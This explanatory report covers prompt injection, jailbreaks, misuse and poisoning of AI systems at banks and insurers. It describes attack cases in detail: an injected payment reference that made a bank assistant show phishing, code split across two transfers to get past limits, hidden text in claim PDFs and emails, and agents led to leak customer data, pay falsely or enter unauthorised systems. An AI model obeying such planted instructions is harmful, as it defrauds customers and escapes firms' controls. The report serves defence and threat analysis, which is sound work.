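# Prompt injection, model misuse and output poisoning: security threats to AI systems in banks and insurers

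## What parts of a bank's or insurer's AI system can be attacked, and by whom?

A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and responds to the text it is given with an answer or a request to use a tool. Banks and insurers build LLMs into systems that answer customers' questions, read documents, assess claims and sometimes start payments. An AI agent is a model that plans steps and acts through tools, for instance by searching records or preparing a payment. Attackers want these systems to pay the wrong person, disclose the wrong record or reach the wrong decision. Often they need only ordinary text, because words in a payment reference or an invoice can change what the model does.

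Criminals also use AI to attack banks. They fake voices and faces, write phishing messages and generate malicious code, all of which work even against a bank that has no AI. The rest of this section covers only attacks on a firm's own AI. Official documents tend to mix the two. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, lists deepfakes and AI-built cyber-attacks alongside attacks on models. A few cases belong to both groups, such as a generated face that gets past an AI identity check.

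### What banks and insurers use AI for

Adoption appears to have sped up since 2024, though the Financial Stability Board gives no industry-wide percentages. Large international banks, trading firms, asset managers and payment companies are furthest along. Banks use AI for fraud detection, credit risk, document processing and internal controls, but are more cautious about using it in core financial decisions. Insurers use it in claims handling, underwriting, customer segmentation and fraud detection, where it is gradually replacing or supplementing fixed rules. Much of this AI is older machine learning that scores transactions or applicants and does not process language. The systems that do include chatbots for routine queries, payments and loan requests; tools that sort complaints; and assistants that draft credit proposals from an applicant's financial documents.

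In one of the report's case studies, an insurer's underwriters receive about 4,000 emailed requests a month for a preliminary assessment of a client. AI now drafts each assessment in about 45 seconds, where staff used to take one to three days, and an underwriter reviews the draft. In another, a large bank runs an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to catch them. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and human analysts approve each rule.

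In both cases the model's output passes through a person before it has any effect. Some firms plan to let agents work alone for longer. JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, has spoken of deploying agents in 2026 that run by themselves for hours, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. He added that security concerns meant such agents were not yet ready for corporate use.

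### Two example systems and their parts

Two invented but typical systems help show where an attacker can get in. The first is an assistant in a retail bank's phone app. When a customer asks why her balance is low, the assistant fetches her recent transactions and explains them. If she asks, it also prepares a payment for her to confirm. The second is an insurer's claims agent. After a collision, a policyholder uploads an accident report, photographs and a garage's invoice. The agent reads them, checks them against the policy and proposes a payment. A claims handler approves it or, for small sums, the claims system pays automatically under a preset rule.

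For each answer, the model reads a single body of text, the context window, which contains the operator's instructions, the user's question, any retrieved records and the results of tools. Models cannot reliably distinguish between these, so it matters who can write to each part of the system.

The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions and is usually invisible to the user. The firm's developers write it, or a vendor's developers if the firm bought the product ready-made. The user's input comes next. In the bank's app, this input comes from the logged-in customer or a thief who has taken over the account. In the claims agent, it comes from the claimant who fills in the form and the handler who asks follow-up questions.

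Many more people write the text in retrieved records. The sender of a payment chooses its reference text, so a stranger can put words into a customer's transaction list by making a very small transfer, even though the list looks like the bank's own data. A claim file contains text from the claimant, the garage, a doctor and perhaps the other driver's lawyer. The claims agent also uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to consult the insurer's policy wordings and a guide to repair prices, which come from staff and data suppliers. RAG fetches documents from a store and places them in the context window so that the model can answer from them.

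Some systems keep notes, called memory, between conversations or cases. The system writes these notes itself from what it has read, so anyone whose text reached an earlier context window may have influenced the contents of a later one.

Banks and insurers often use another company's model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024), a threat catalogue from FS-ISAC, the financial industry's body for sharing information on cyber threats, therefore divides its diagram of an LLM application into the firm's domain and the outside provider's. The provider trains and updates the model, but everyone whose writing is in the training data has also had a tiny influence on it. If a firm trains the model further on its own examples, the people who wrote those examples influence it too.

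Tools are the functions that the model may call, such as looking up a balance or preparing a payment. The firm's developers decide which tools exist and how much access each one has. Whatever a tool returns goes into the context window, so the people who control the database or outside service behind it can also write text into that window. Tools also allow a manipulated model to take harmful actions as well as produce bad text. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a news report on the final version of the international recommendations, describes a test at a large life insurer in which manipulated AI agents tried to get into systems they had no authority to use. One tried to delete data files.

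The model writes the output, but everyone who wrote the material upstream of it influences the result. The output then passes to the system that acts on it, here the payment system or the claims ledger. The process layer around that system consists of the business rules, limits, approvals and reconciliations that decide whether the output takes effect. The firm's own staff set these controls, and how much they matter depends on how much happens automatically. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of research on attacks against financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's output often triggers further automated steps, such as blocking a transaction or approving credit, with little chance for a person to intervene. A small deviation can then spread, and it can persist if the system later learns from its own results.

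### The attackers and what they can reach

A threat model describes what needs protecting, who might attack it, what they can reach and what they want. For the two example systems, the assets are money, customer data, the correctness of decisions, the availability of the service and the model itself. Correctness is listed separately from money because when an insurer wrongly refuses a valid claim, the customer loses money but the insurer does not.

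| Attacker | Usual aim | Reach in the bank's assistant | Reach in the claims agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside fraudster | Money, customer data | Payment references and sender names | Invoices, reports and letters that enter someone else's claim |
| Customer | Money, a favourable decision, other customers' data | The chat box | The claim form and every uploaded document |
| Employee | Money, data, revenge | System prompt, document store, tool permissions, payment limits | The same, plus the price guide and approval rules |
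| Supplier, or an intruder at a supplier | Data, money, disruption | The model, its updates, results from outside tools | The same, plus repair-price data |
| Competitor | The model, or the decision rules it reveals | The chat box, as an ordinary customer | The claim form, as an ordinary policyholder |

Few of these attackers have to break into anything. Zeng and colleagues observe that attackers in finance often work through legitimate channels, and the table includes examples of this. A fraudster who sends a small payment with a strange reference is using the payment system as designed. Employees have the widest reach, and several of their routes of attack, such as changing a payment limit, existed long before LLMs. Attackers more often go through suppliers than suppliers carry out attacks themselves, and many firms depend on the same few suppliers.

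Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. Customers and competitors usually see only its inputs and outputs, which security researchers call black-box access. An attacker with white-box access can also see the model's internals. FS-ISAC gives white-box attacks less weight than attacks made with little or partial knowledge. This suits a firm that rents its model through an API, but it is less suitable for a firm that runs a model with published weights, because an attacker can download the same model and practise on it.

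### Four threats and where they enter

The first threat, prompt injection, comes in two forms. In direct prompt injection, the user types text meant to override the operator's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in material that the system later reads, such as retrieved records or tool results. The user may be innocent in this case. For example, a bank's customer asks about her balance, and the system reads hostile instructions hidden in her transaction records.

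A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safety training or rules forbid. The term overlaps with direct injection, and many writers treat the two as synonyms. FS-ISAC uses "jailbreak" more narrowly, for a lasting state in which the model keeps ignoring its safeguards without further tricks from the attacker.

Interface misuse is the use of a model's ordinary, authorised interface for purposes its operator did not intend, without the attacker having to override anything. A competitor might send thousands of reasonable questions to copy the model's behaviour. A claimant might file small variations on a claim to learn which sums the system pays without review, and a vandal might send requests that need a lot of computing until the service slows down or the operator's bill rises. These requests arrive through the same chat box, form or API as legitimate ones, so misuse is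 hard to detect from any single request.

Output poisoning has no settled definition. The Financial Stability Board and FS-ISAC don't include the term in their lists of attack types, and the survey by Zeng and colleagues doesn't include it among its attack classes. Here it means corrupting a model's output by tampering with its training data, documents, memory or tool results. For example, if someone raises the figures in the insurer's repair-price guide, the claims agent still works as designed but proposes payments that are too high on every claim that uses those figures. This differs from prompt injection because the altered guide contains no instruction.

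Prompt injection and output poisoning can overlap. An instruction planted in an agent's memory is an injection because of how it gets in, but it is also poisoning because it has a lasting effect on later answers. A claimant who submits an inflated invoice, however, is committing plain fraud, because the lie might fool a human handler just as well and nobody has tampered with the sources the agent uses to check the claim.

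The remaining threat is an attack through an outside supplier. An intruder who gets into an LLM provider's systems may gain access to stored prompts, training data and document stores, according to FS-ISAC. The other threats can also come through a supplier, for example when a data vendor delivers the falsified price guide.

### How the industry's lists of attacks differ

The Financial Stability Board lists poisoning, which means feeding biased or incorrect data into a model's training, and four kinds of malicious input: prompt injection, jailbreaking, evasion and extraction. In evasion, an attacker makes small, hard-to-detect changes to an input so that the model gets it wrong, such as altering an image slightly so that a security system misclassifies it. In extraction, an attacker reverse-engineers a model to learn about its design, parameters or training data. The Board separately lists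 memory poisoning as a risk of AI agents, in which an attacker injects malicious data into an agent's knowledge base and so influences its behaviour over time.

FS-ISAC's older catalogue, from February 2024, is longer and looser. It defines fifteen threats, twelve classed as new to generative AI and three as existing cyber threats. Several, including hallucination (confident but false output) and social bias, need no attacker. Unlike the 2026 list of attacks, the catalogue includes denial of service and excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it should have. It also separates direct from indirect prompt injection, whereas the 2026 definition refers only to someone who manipulates prompts with malicious content. That omission matters for a bank's assistant, because a firm that thinks of injection as something users type will monitor the chat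 box and overlook malicious instructions in payment references.

The same attack can also have different names. If an intruder plants hostile instructions in the document store that the claims agent retrieves from, FS-ISAC would call it a stored prompt injection, but it could count as memory poisoning under the Financial Stability Board's terms. If two firms report the same kind of incident under different names, their reports will be hard to compare, as will any attack counts based on them.

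In an academic survey, Zeng and colleagues sort attacks on financial AI into seventeen subtypes by the stage at which they occur: training and updating, deployment, or day-to-day operation. Ten of the subtypes involve corrupting a model's training or altering its inputs just enough to change its decision, and the examples are mostly fraud detectors, credit models and trading systems. The other seven cover prompt injection and deepfakes aimed at identity checks. Zeng and colleagues also warn that attacks on workflows run by LLM agents are developing faster than peer review can follow.

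## How does prompt injection work?

Before a bank's assistant answers a customer, the application around the model joins the parts of the context window end to end. The model turns this text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts its answer one token at a time. If the assistant has fetched thirty transactions, their payment references are in the same sequence as the bank's own rules. Training has made the model good at following instructions, and an instruction in a payment reference can look much like one in the system prompt.

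Model providers put markers around the operator's text, the user's text and the results of tools, and they train their models to give the operator's text more weight. But the markers are themselves tokens in the sequence, and the extra weight is only a learned tendency, which usually holds but which nothing inside the model guarantees. In ordinary software, a security boundary is the place where the system determines what to trust and what to allow. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), states that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data" inside a prompt (David C, 2025).

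### The comparison with SQL injection

In September 2022, Riley Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 model to translate a passage into French. The passage contained a line directing the model to write a taunt instead, and GPT-3 wrote the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the passage might contain tricks. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and compared the attack to SQL injection, one of the best-known attacks on websites.

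SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose a website builds its queries by pasting whatever a visitor types as a username into a line of SQL. If a visitor types a quotation mark followed by a database command, the quotation mark can end the username early, and the database then runs the command, which might delete the whole table of users. A parameterised query prevents this. The program supplies a query with a blank in it and passes the visitor's text separately as the value for that blank. The database then treats a command typed into the username box as a username, which matches nobody. The programmer doesn't have to guess what attackers might type, because no text in that box can become a command.

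Willison hoped that model providers would build something similar, with one slot for instructions and another for data. OpenAI already offered a model with both slots, but text in the data slot could still take over the model. Somebody also found a way around a format that put the untrusted text in quotation marks. By April 2023, Willison thought separating instructions from data would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the language model architecture of the time.

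David C explains why prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection. A database engine executes instructions and stores or uses data, so a fix can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can try to detect attacks, train models to favour instructions over anything in the data, or label the data more clearly, but these measures only make attacks harder, whereas parameterised queries make SQL injection impossible. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have such a fix, and worries that web developers who know SQL injection will assume it already has one. Even with a complete fix available, SQL injection led to about a decade of break-ins and data leaks before safer defaults spread.

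Part of the difficulty is that a claims agent has to interpret a doctor's letter and let it change the summary, whereas a database can process a username without interpreting it. Honest letters also contain requests that the insurer wants the agent to notice, such as asking the insurer to pay the garage directly. The wording alone doesn't show whether a request is legitimate, because that depends on who made it and what that person may ask for.

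For this reason, David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that can be tricked into using its powers for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", meaning designers have to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack instead. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

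### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the attacker is the user. Early attacks were meant to cause embarrassment or expose secrets. Within days of Willison's post, for example, people were getting a recruitment startup's Twitter bot to reveal its instructions and write threats. In a bank, direct injection does harm when the assistant has access to things the customer doesn't, such as other people's records, confidential lending rules or a tool for issuing refunds. A customer who tricks the assistant into listing his own transactions gains nothing.

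Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker doesn't interact with the system directly. They tested it on Bing's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, and on applications they built themselves. Bing's chatbot could read the web page a user had open, and instructions on the page affected its answers even when the user couldn't see them. An attacker can leave instructions where a system will retrieve them, such as on a website or in a document store, send them by email, or trick users into pasting them in. A short first instruction can direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The attacker may only need to state a goal, since a capable model can work out the steps.

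Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's program. The comparison helps explain why the usual signs of a break-in are missing. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, notes in *Understanding Generative AI and Prompt Injection Fundamentals* that the attacker needs no unauthorised access. The AI system already has legitimate access to the firm's data, and the injection redirects that access to another purpose.

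### The two-cent transfer at bunq

The security firm Blue41 tested indirect prompt injection at the Dutch bank bunq by using a payment reference. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe the test in Blue41's own case study, *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*. They call bunq Europe's second-largest digital bank, with more than 20 million customers. bunq (2025) says that its assistant, Finn, works in 38 languages and has answered millions of queries, though the case study doesn't name the assistant that Blue41 tested.

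The attack took one bank transfer and one ordinary question:

1. The attacker sends the target €0.02 and puts the injected instructions in the transaction description. The attacker does nothing else.
2. Later, the customer opens the bank's app and asks the assistant for an overview of recent transactions.
3. The assistant fetches the transactions, including the €0.02 transfer, and places them in the model's context window.
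4. The model treats the description as an instruction. Its reply includes a phishing message that looks like a request from the bank to log in again.

The customer sees this message inside the bank's own app, from the bank's assistant. Phishing emails usually have a strange sender or a vague greeting, but this message could mention real transactions because the assistant has just read them. The attacker needs no malware or access to the customer's phone.

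bunq had guardrails in place, meaning filters or classifiers that check text going into or coming out of a model. The case study shows a crude injection that the guardrail caught with high confidence, and a more careful one that resembled ordinary transaction data. The careful version contained none of the familiar phrases about ignoring earlier instructions. Taken alone, the description looked harmless, and it became dangerous only when the assistant put it into the context window and wrote an answer from it. A filter that examines one field at a time has little chance of seeing this.

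Blue41 and bunq discussed four remedies: giving the assistant fewer of the fields that strangers can fill in, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links to outside sites, and monitoring the assistant for unusual output. Vissers and Van hamme write that the two firms then jointly confirmed that the changes had resolved the vulnerability. They don't say which of the four bunq adopted, so it is unclear which remedies were effective.

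Blue41's account of its controlled demonstration also omits the number of attempts and the name of the model. The firm sells monitoring for AI agents, one of the remedies it recommends. On another version of the page, Blue41 calls the client only "a leading European bank".

An independent test at a different bank makes the basic finding more credible. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes the security firm's test of the chatbot at its own business bank, which it doesn't name. The testers asked the chatbot to add a payee whose name contained web-page code. The chatbot repeated the name in its reply, and the bank's page ran the code instead of displaying it. This is cross-site scripting (XSS), a web flaw much older than language models. Something blocked the best-known version of the code, but a rarer one worked within two minutes of the testers first using the chatbot.

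So far the testers could attack only themselves. To reach another customer, they hid white text in an invoice PDF, and the code ran when a user uploaded the invoice and asked the chatbot to add the payee. They also tried payment references. European SEPA transfers limit these to 140 characters and forbid the angle brackets that web code needs. The testers therefore split the code across two one-cent transfers, used substitutes for the forbidden characters, and had the model reassemble it. A conventional banking website would probably have displayed the references as gibberish.

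The evidence for the payment route is weaker than for the invoice. The testers didn't want to send many strange payments through a live bank, so in their recording the user's own question repeats some of the instructions. They didn't show the whole attack working from an ordinary question. Once the code ran, it could send requests to the bank as the logged-in customer. The testers used it only to fetch the user's email address, but they thought multi-factor authentication was the only remaining barrier to emptying the account.

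They reported the flaw on 13 July 2026. The bank at first thought users could exploit it only against themselves, but fixed it two days after the report. Its page now seems to display any code in the chatbot's replies as plain text, which stops the code from running. A payment reference could presumably still change what the chatbot writes.

### Hidden text in a claim file

Insurers are exposed to prompt injection mainly through documents. The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, found that nearly two-thirds of 347 European insurers were using generative AI, most of them at the proof-of-concept stage. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), 64% of the uses were internal, including document analysis and data extraction. Such a system receives a claimant's documents even if the claimant never chats with it.

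A PDF can contain text that a person won't see, such as white letters on a white background. Software that extracts the text for a model includes these letters. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark for this attack, treats the mismatch between the displayed page and the extracted text as the root of the problem. Comments in a web page and fonts that display one letter while storing another create the same mismatch. Zeng and colleagues add zero-width characters and look-alike letters to this list, which can also get an instruction past a filter.

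Current models still read text that is hidden from people. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave the AI assistants Claude and Codex an algebra quiz with five printed problems and a sixth that was invisible on the page. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway. This shows that hidden text can change what an assistant does. It isn't evidence that either assistant would follow a hidden order to approve a claim, because an extra algebra problem is harmless and fits the task.

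Suppose a claimant reporting a car accident hides an instruction in the report to record only that the damage is minor and nobody was hurt. The *Use Case Catalog* (2026), a draft analysis of AI designs in insurance, describes a typical intake system with five model calls in a row. The first extracts the facts from the report. The second picks the line of business, such as motor or property, and the third rates how serious the claim is. The fourth compares the claim with the policy, and the fifth writes a summary and suggests which team should handle the claim.

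The injection only has to succeed at the first call. After that, the false facts are passed on as ordinary form entries, without the hidden line, and each later call builds on them. A low severity rating can also mean that the claim gets less scrutiny. Staff still review the result before it enters the claims system, but they see a normal-looking record with a consistent summary, and would have to compare it with the original report to find the problem.

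Like the catalogue, Guidewire's *Securing a Claim Summarization Agent* describes a risk, not an incident. Its example is a lawyer's demand letter with a hidden text layer, which could contain instructions to override the insurer's own report, extract data or redirect the agent. Guidewire supplies claims software and has little reason to exaggerate a danger in its own product. It calls claim summarisation the highest-risk pattern on its platform because the agent is designed to read outsiders' documents.

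The same trick has been used in neighbouring fields. In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a lawsuit in Connecticut, a litigant without a lawyer hid instructions to AI systems in a filing in tiny white text, according to Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge*. The court sanctioned the litigant, according to LawFuel's *Is This Hidden AI Prompt a New Problem for Lawyers?* (2026). Insurers are regularly involved in lawsuits and read the other side's filings. Job applicants have much the same incentive as claimants, and *PhantomLint* (2025), which built a detector for hidden prompts, found them in numerous CVs, almost all directing the model to recommend the candidate.

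Attackers also inject prompts through email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda, an email security firm, found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign targeting payments that Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails contained invoices for about $88,000 and went mostly to financial controllers. The senders posed as the target firm's founders or chief executive, added fake earlier replies and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. The visible text was ordinary invoice fraud, but the emails also contained an instruction in invisible characters for any AI agent that read the inbox.

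### From a wrong answer to a payment

The damage a hidden sentence can do depends on the system that reads it. According to David C, the worst case is that an attacker can do anything they could do with direct access to the model's tools. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents in commerce and finance, distinguishes four levels of autonomy. An advisory agent only makes recommendations. A supervised agent carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits. A delegated agent handles a broad range of transactions with periodic human review. A fully autonomous agent manages money towards goals that people have set.

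In an advisory system, an injection can only mislead the user, but that can be expensive. At bunq, the false login request could have led a customer to give an attacker access to their account. The *Use Case Catalog* describes an agent that researches companies for underwriters by reading the open web. A company that wants cheaper insurance could plant flattering text on its site, and the agent might stop searching early because it seems to have enough information. The insurer would then charge too little for the risk, even though nobody had altered its systems.

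To leak data, an attacker needs the data to be in the model's context window and a way to send it out. Greshake and colleagues pointed to assistants that both read and send email, since one message can deliver the instruction and another can send out the data. A chat window may be enough if it displays images from the web. The model can write a customer's details into the address of an image on the attacker's server, and the app sends them there when it tries to load the image. Blue41 suggested restricting outside links, which closes off much of this route.

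A prompt injection can trigger payments if the system is able to make them. The claims agent from the earlier example, which pays small sums under a preset rule, is roughly a supervised agent. A successful injection could make it issue a false payment up to its limit, and the attacker could try again with another claim. The *Use Case Catalog* also describes a more powerful agent that can change a claim's status, set the reserve (the money an insurer puts aside for a claim) and issue payments. A malicious instruction in a garage's estimate could make this agent pay too much. The agent also writes the justification for each payment, so the file would contain a plausible explanation for the manipulated decision, and an auditor who read only the file might find nothing wrong.

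Attackers are already trying to make AI agents take actions. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

### Fields that outsiders can write to

To find where indirect injection can enter its systems, a firm has to trace which text comes from outside. The table combines the fields that Vissers and Van hamme, Positive Security, Guidewire and the *Use Case Catalog* mention.

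| Field | Who can write to it | AI system that may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment references and transaction descriptions | Anyone who sends the customer money | Banking assistant, fraud-detection agent |
| Payee names and merchant details | Merchants, and people who send invoices | Banking assistant |
| Invoices and other uploaded PDFs | Suppliers and fraudsters | Payment assistant, claims agent |
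| Emails and attachments | Anyone who has the address | Email assistant |
| Support messages and notes in customer records | Customers, often through staff who copy their words | Service chatbot |
| Loss reports, web forms and call transcripts | Claimants | Claims intake system |
| Repair estimates and replies from vendors' systems | Garages, contractors and data suppliers | Claims agent |
| Medical reports, demand letters and court filings | Doctors, claimants and opposing lawyers | Claims summariser, litigation assistant |
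| File names and document metadata | Anyone who submits a file | Litigation assistant |
| Public web pages | The company applying for cover, or a competitor | Underwriting research agent |

The fields differ in how much text they can hold. A SEPA payment reference is limited to 140 characters, while a medical report can run to dozens of pages, which leaves room for a hidden paragraph.

Some of these fields look internal. Guidewire counts notes written by adjusters, the insurer's own claims handlers, as untrusted. When an adjuster pastes a sentence from a claimant's email into the notes, the claimant's words become part of a record that the insurer would normally trust.

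## How often do prompt injection attacks succeed, in tests and in the field?

When an outside security firm tested the strongest late-2026 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on office tasks, between 2% and 10% of its attacks succeeded. Financial agents built on models from 2025 or earlier did worse, with between 7% and 50% of attacks succeeding. These attack success rates are the share of attempts in a test that reach the attacker's goal. They depend heavily on who wrote the attacks, what the agent was doing and how many tries the attacker got.

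There is much less evidence from real attacks than from tests. Researchers have found text on public websites written to make AI agents send money, but confirmed losses at banks and insurers appear to be very few.

### Tests on banking and insurance agents

Much of the testing began with AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024. It simulates an agent's tools and the data it can read, and testers insert injections at marked places in that data. Each test pairs a user's task, such as summarising a bank statement, with an attacker's goal. The banking part has 11 tools, 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals, which makes 144 pairs. An attack counts as successful only if the agent carries out the attacker's goal. AgentDojo also measures how often the agent finishes the user's task, with and without an attack.

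Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) used the banking tasks to study a more realistic kind of leak in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*. In the original tests, an agent could leak only data that was already in the material the attacker controlled. They instead tried to extract everything the agent had seen during its task, such as the customer's balance and address. In the injected text, they addressed the model by name, posed as the customer, and asked the agent to email the data to the attacker first. They tried four versions on six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4.

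About 20% of the attacks succeeded against most models. Llama 4 was the exception, at 40%. Success depended heavily on what the attacker asked for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data in 93% of tests when the request left out the password, but never when the request was for the password alone. When the attacker asked for the password and one other item, the models often leaked only the other item. In those tests, only GPT-3.5 Turbo (three of 16 tasks, or 18.75%) and Llama 4 (two of 16, or 12.5%) leaked the password. More models leaked it when the attacker asked for two other items as well.

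Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that safety training had made the models cautious about revealing passwords. It seems to have had less effect on how they protected balances and addresses, which a fraudster could use to impersonate the bank on the phone. When they extended the test to 48 tasks, the average success rate was about 15%. Attacks worked best when the customer's own request involved extracting data or authorising something, because the attacker's request then resembled the agent's existing task. All six models are now old, so the 20% figure is no guide to a system that a bank would buy today.

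*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built specifically for finance. It has 31 scenarios based on real regulatory cases, covering lending, insurance, securities, payments, risk management and money-laundering checks. The agent works with a database that it can change, and the software around the agent checks permissions and keeps an audit log. An attack counts as successful if it leads to an observable breach, such as an approval that the rules forbid. Earlier tests often judged success from the agent's text alone, even though an agent can write that it has made a payment without making one.

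Financial compliance staff and security researchers wrote attacks for 107 vulnerabilities, a language model produced variants, and experts checked them. Each vulnerability has eight attacks, one per technique, for a total of 856. The table shows the results for six of the ten models, before any extra defences were added.

| Model | All attacks | Insurance | Payments | Vulnerabilities that at least one technique opened |
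|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 65.2% | 41.1% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 50.0% | 34.8% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 36.6% | 21.4% | 57.9% |
| Gemini-Flash-Preview | 23.6% | 11.6% | 31.2% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 5.4% | 6.2% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 4.5% | 8.9% | 26.2% |

Only 214 of the 856 attacks are prompt injection as Yang and colleagues define it. Half are jailbreaks, and the rest impersonate someone in authority or play on emotions. For some models, the overall success rate is still a fair guide to the rate for injection. Against Qwen3-Max, the two injection techniques succeeded 38.3% and 64.5% of the time, an average of 51.4%. But most of the eight techniques seem to be things a user would type to the agent, so FinVault is better evidence about dishonest customers and employees than about hidden text in a garage's invoice.

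Yang and colleagues single out insurance as a weak area because its decisions leave the agent a lot of discretion. Qwen3-Max's results fit this, but insurance was the strongest of the six business areas for Gemini-Flash-Preview, and both Claude models did better there than they did on average. The insurance part has only four scenarios. In this test, results varied much more by model than by business area.

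Both tests use invented customers and simulated systems. Researchers who publish work on financial AI have little alternative. Zeng and colleagues note that firms' data and deployment settings are proprietary, and that other researchers can't easily reproduce work that relies on them.

### Results for models released in 2026

The widest comparison of current models is *FrontierBreach*, by PromptArmor, which sells AI security services. It took professional tasks from GDPval, an existing benchmark, and planted attacks modelled on ones PromptArmor's own researchers had discovered. One task it gives as an example is analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attacker's aims include stealing data, installing ransomware and changing systems without permission. The table pairs newer models with others, mostly older, from the same developer.

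| Developer | Newer model | Attacks that succeeded | Comparison model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% (±2.2) | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 22.4% (±5.9) |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% (±3.8) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% (±6.7) |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% (±4.2) | Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% (±4.2) |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 15.2% (±5.1) | Muse Spark 1.1 | 38.6% (±6.9) |
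| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 33.3% (±6.7) | Grok 4.5 | 91.4% (±4.0) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% (±7.1) | Kimi K3 | 31.4% (±6.6) |

Newer models usually resisted more attacks, but Kimi K3.1 Pro resisted fewer than Kimi K3, so a bank that updates its model can't assume the new one is safer. Some pairs differ in size as well as age, since Google's Flash models are its smaller ones.

The margins of error are wide because the test is small. The percentages are consistent with 210 runs per model, perhaps 42 cases run five times each. That is too few to tell whether GPT-6 Astra is more resistant than Claude Fable 5.2, but plenty to distinguish both from Grok 4.7. If repeated runs of the same case tend to end the same way, the true margins are wider still. PromptArmor has a commercial reason to find weaknesses, and it advertises that its attacks succeed more often against leading models than the attacks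 in other benchmarks do. Its test is closer to a stress test than to a sample of the attacks a bank's assistant would meet.

OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and PromptArmor's figures support this. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and GPT-6 Luna resisted 95.80%, so 2.87% and 4.20% succeeded. Cross takes these figures from a blog's analysis of *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an OpenAI safety document from 7 October that has a section on prompt injection. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, but this matters less to a bank whose assistant reads strangers' payment references, because an injection hidden in a reference is indirect.

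Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 5 for prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which Opus 5 controlled a web browser. In a more general test by Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI security, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8.

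Opus 5 therefore has published success rates of 0%, 2.0% and 10.0%. All three can be correct, because the tests used different attacks, tasks and surrounding software. The 0% result doesn't rule out occasional successes, since a test with 129 independent scenarios would still produce none one time in twenty if the true rate were about 2.3%. It also covers only attacks like the ones Anthropic tried.

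These results replace several higher figures that still circulate, including success rates of 63% after 100 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 78.6% after 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6. Both are poor guides to current models, but they are among the few published figures on what happens when an attacker keeps trying.

### What a success rate depends on

A fixed test, such as AgentDojo's standard attacks or FinVault's 856 cases, runs the same prepared attacks against every model. Fixed tests are simple to repeat and make models easy to compare. But an attacker who fails would normally try something else, and developers may have trained their models to resist attacks that have been public for years. A low attack success rate on a fixed test may therefore mean only that the attacks are out of date.

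An adaptive attacker changes the attack based on how the system responds. VentureBeat, comparing how Anthropic and OpenAI test their models, describes campaigns of 200 attempts against Claude in which the attacking software used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find what worked. OpenAI reported resistance to attempted jailbreaks. The two companies' percentages measure different things, so a bank choosing between their models shouldn't compare them directly.

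People can also act as adaptive attackers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied indirect injection through a large public competition. Their team came from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Outsiders are likely to try ideas that a developer's own staff would miss, though some of the developers helped write up the results.

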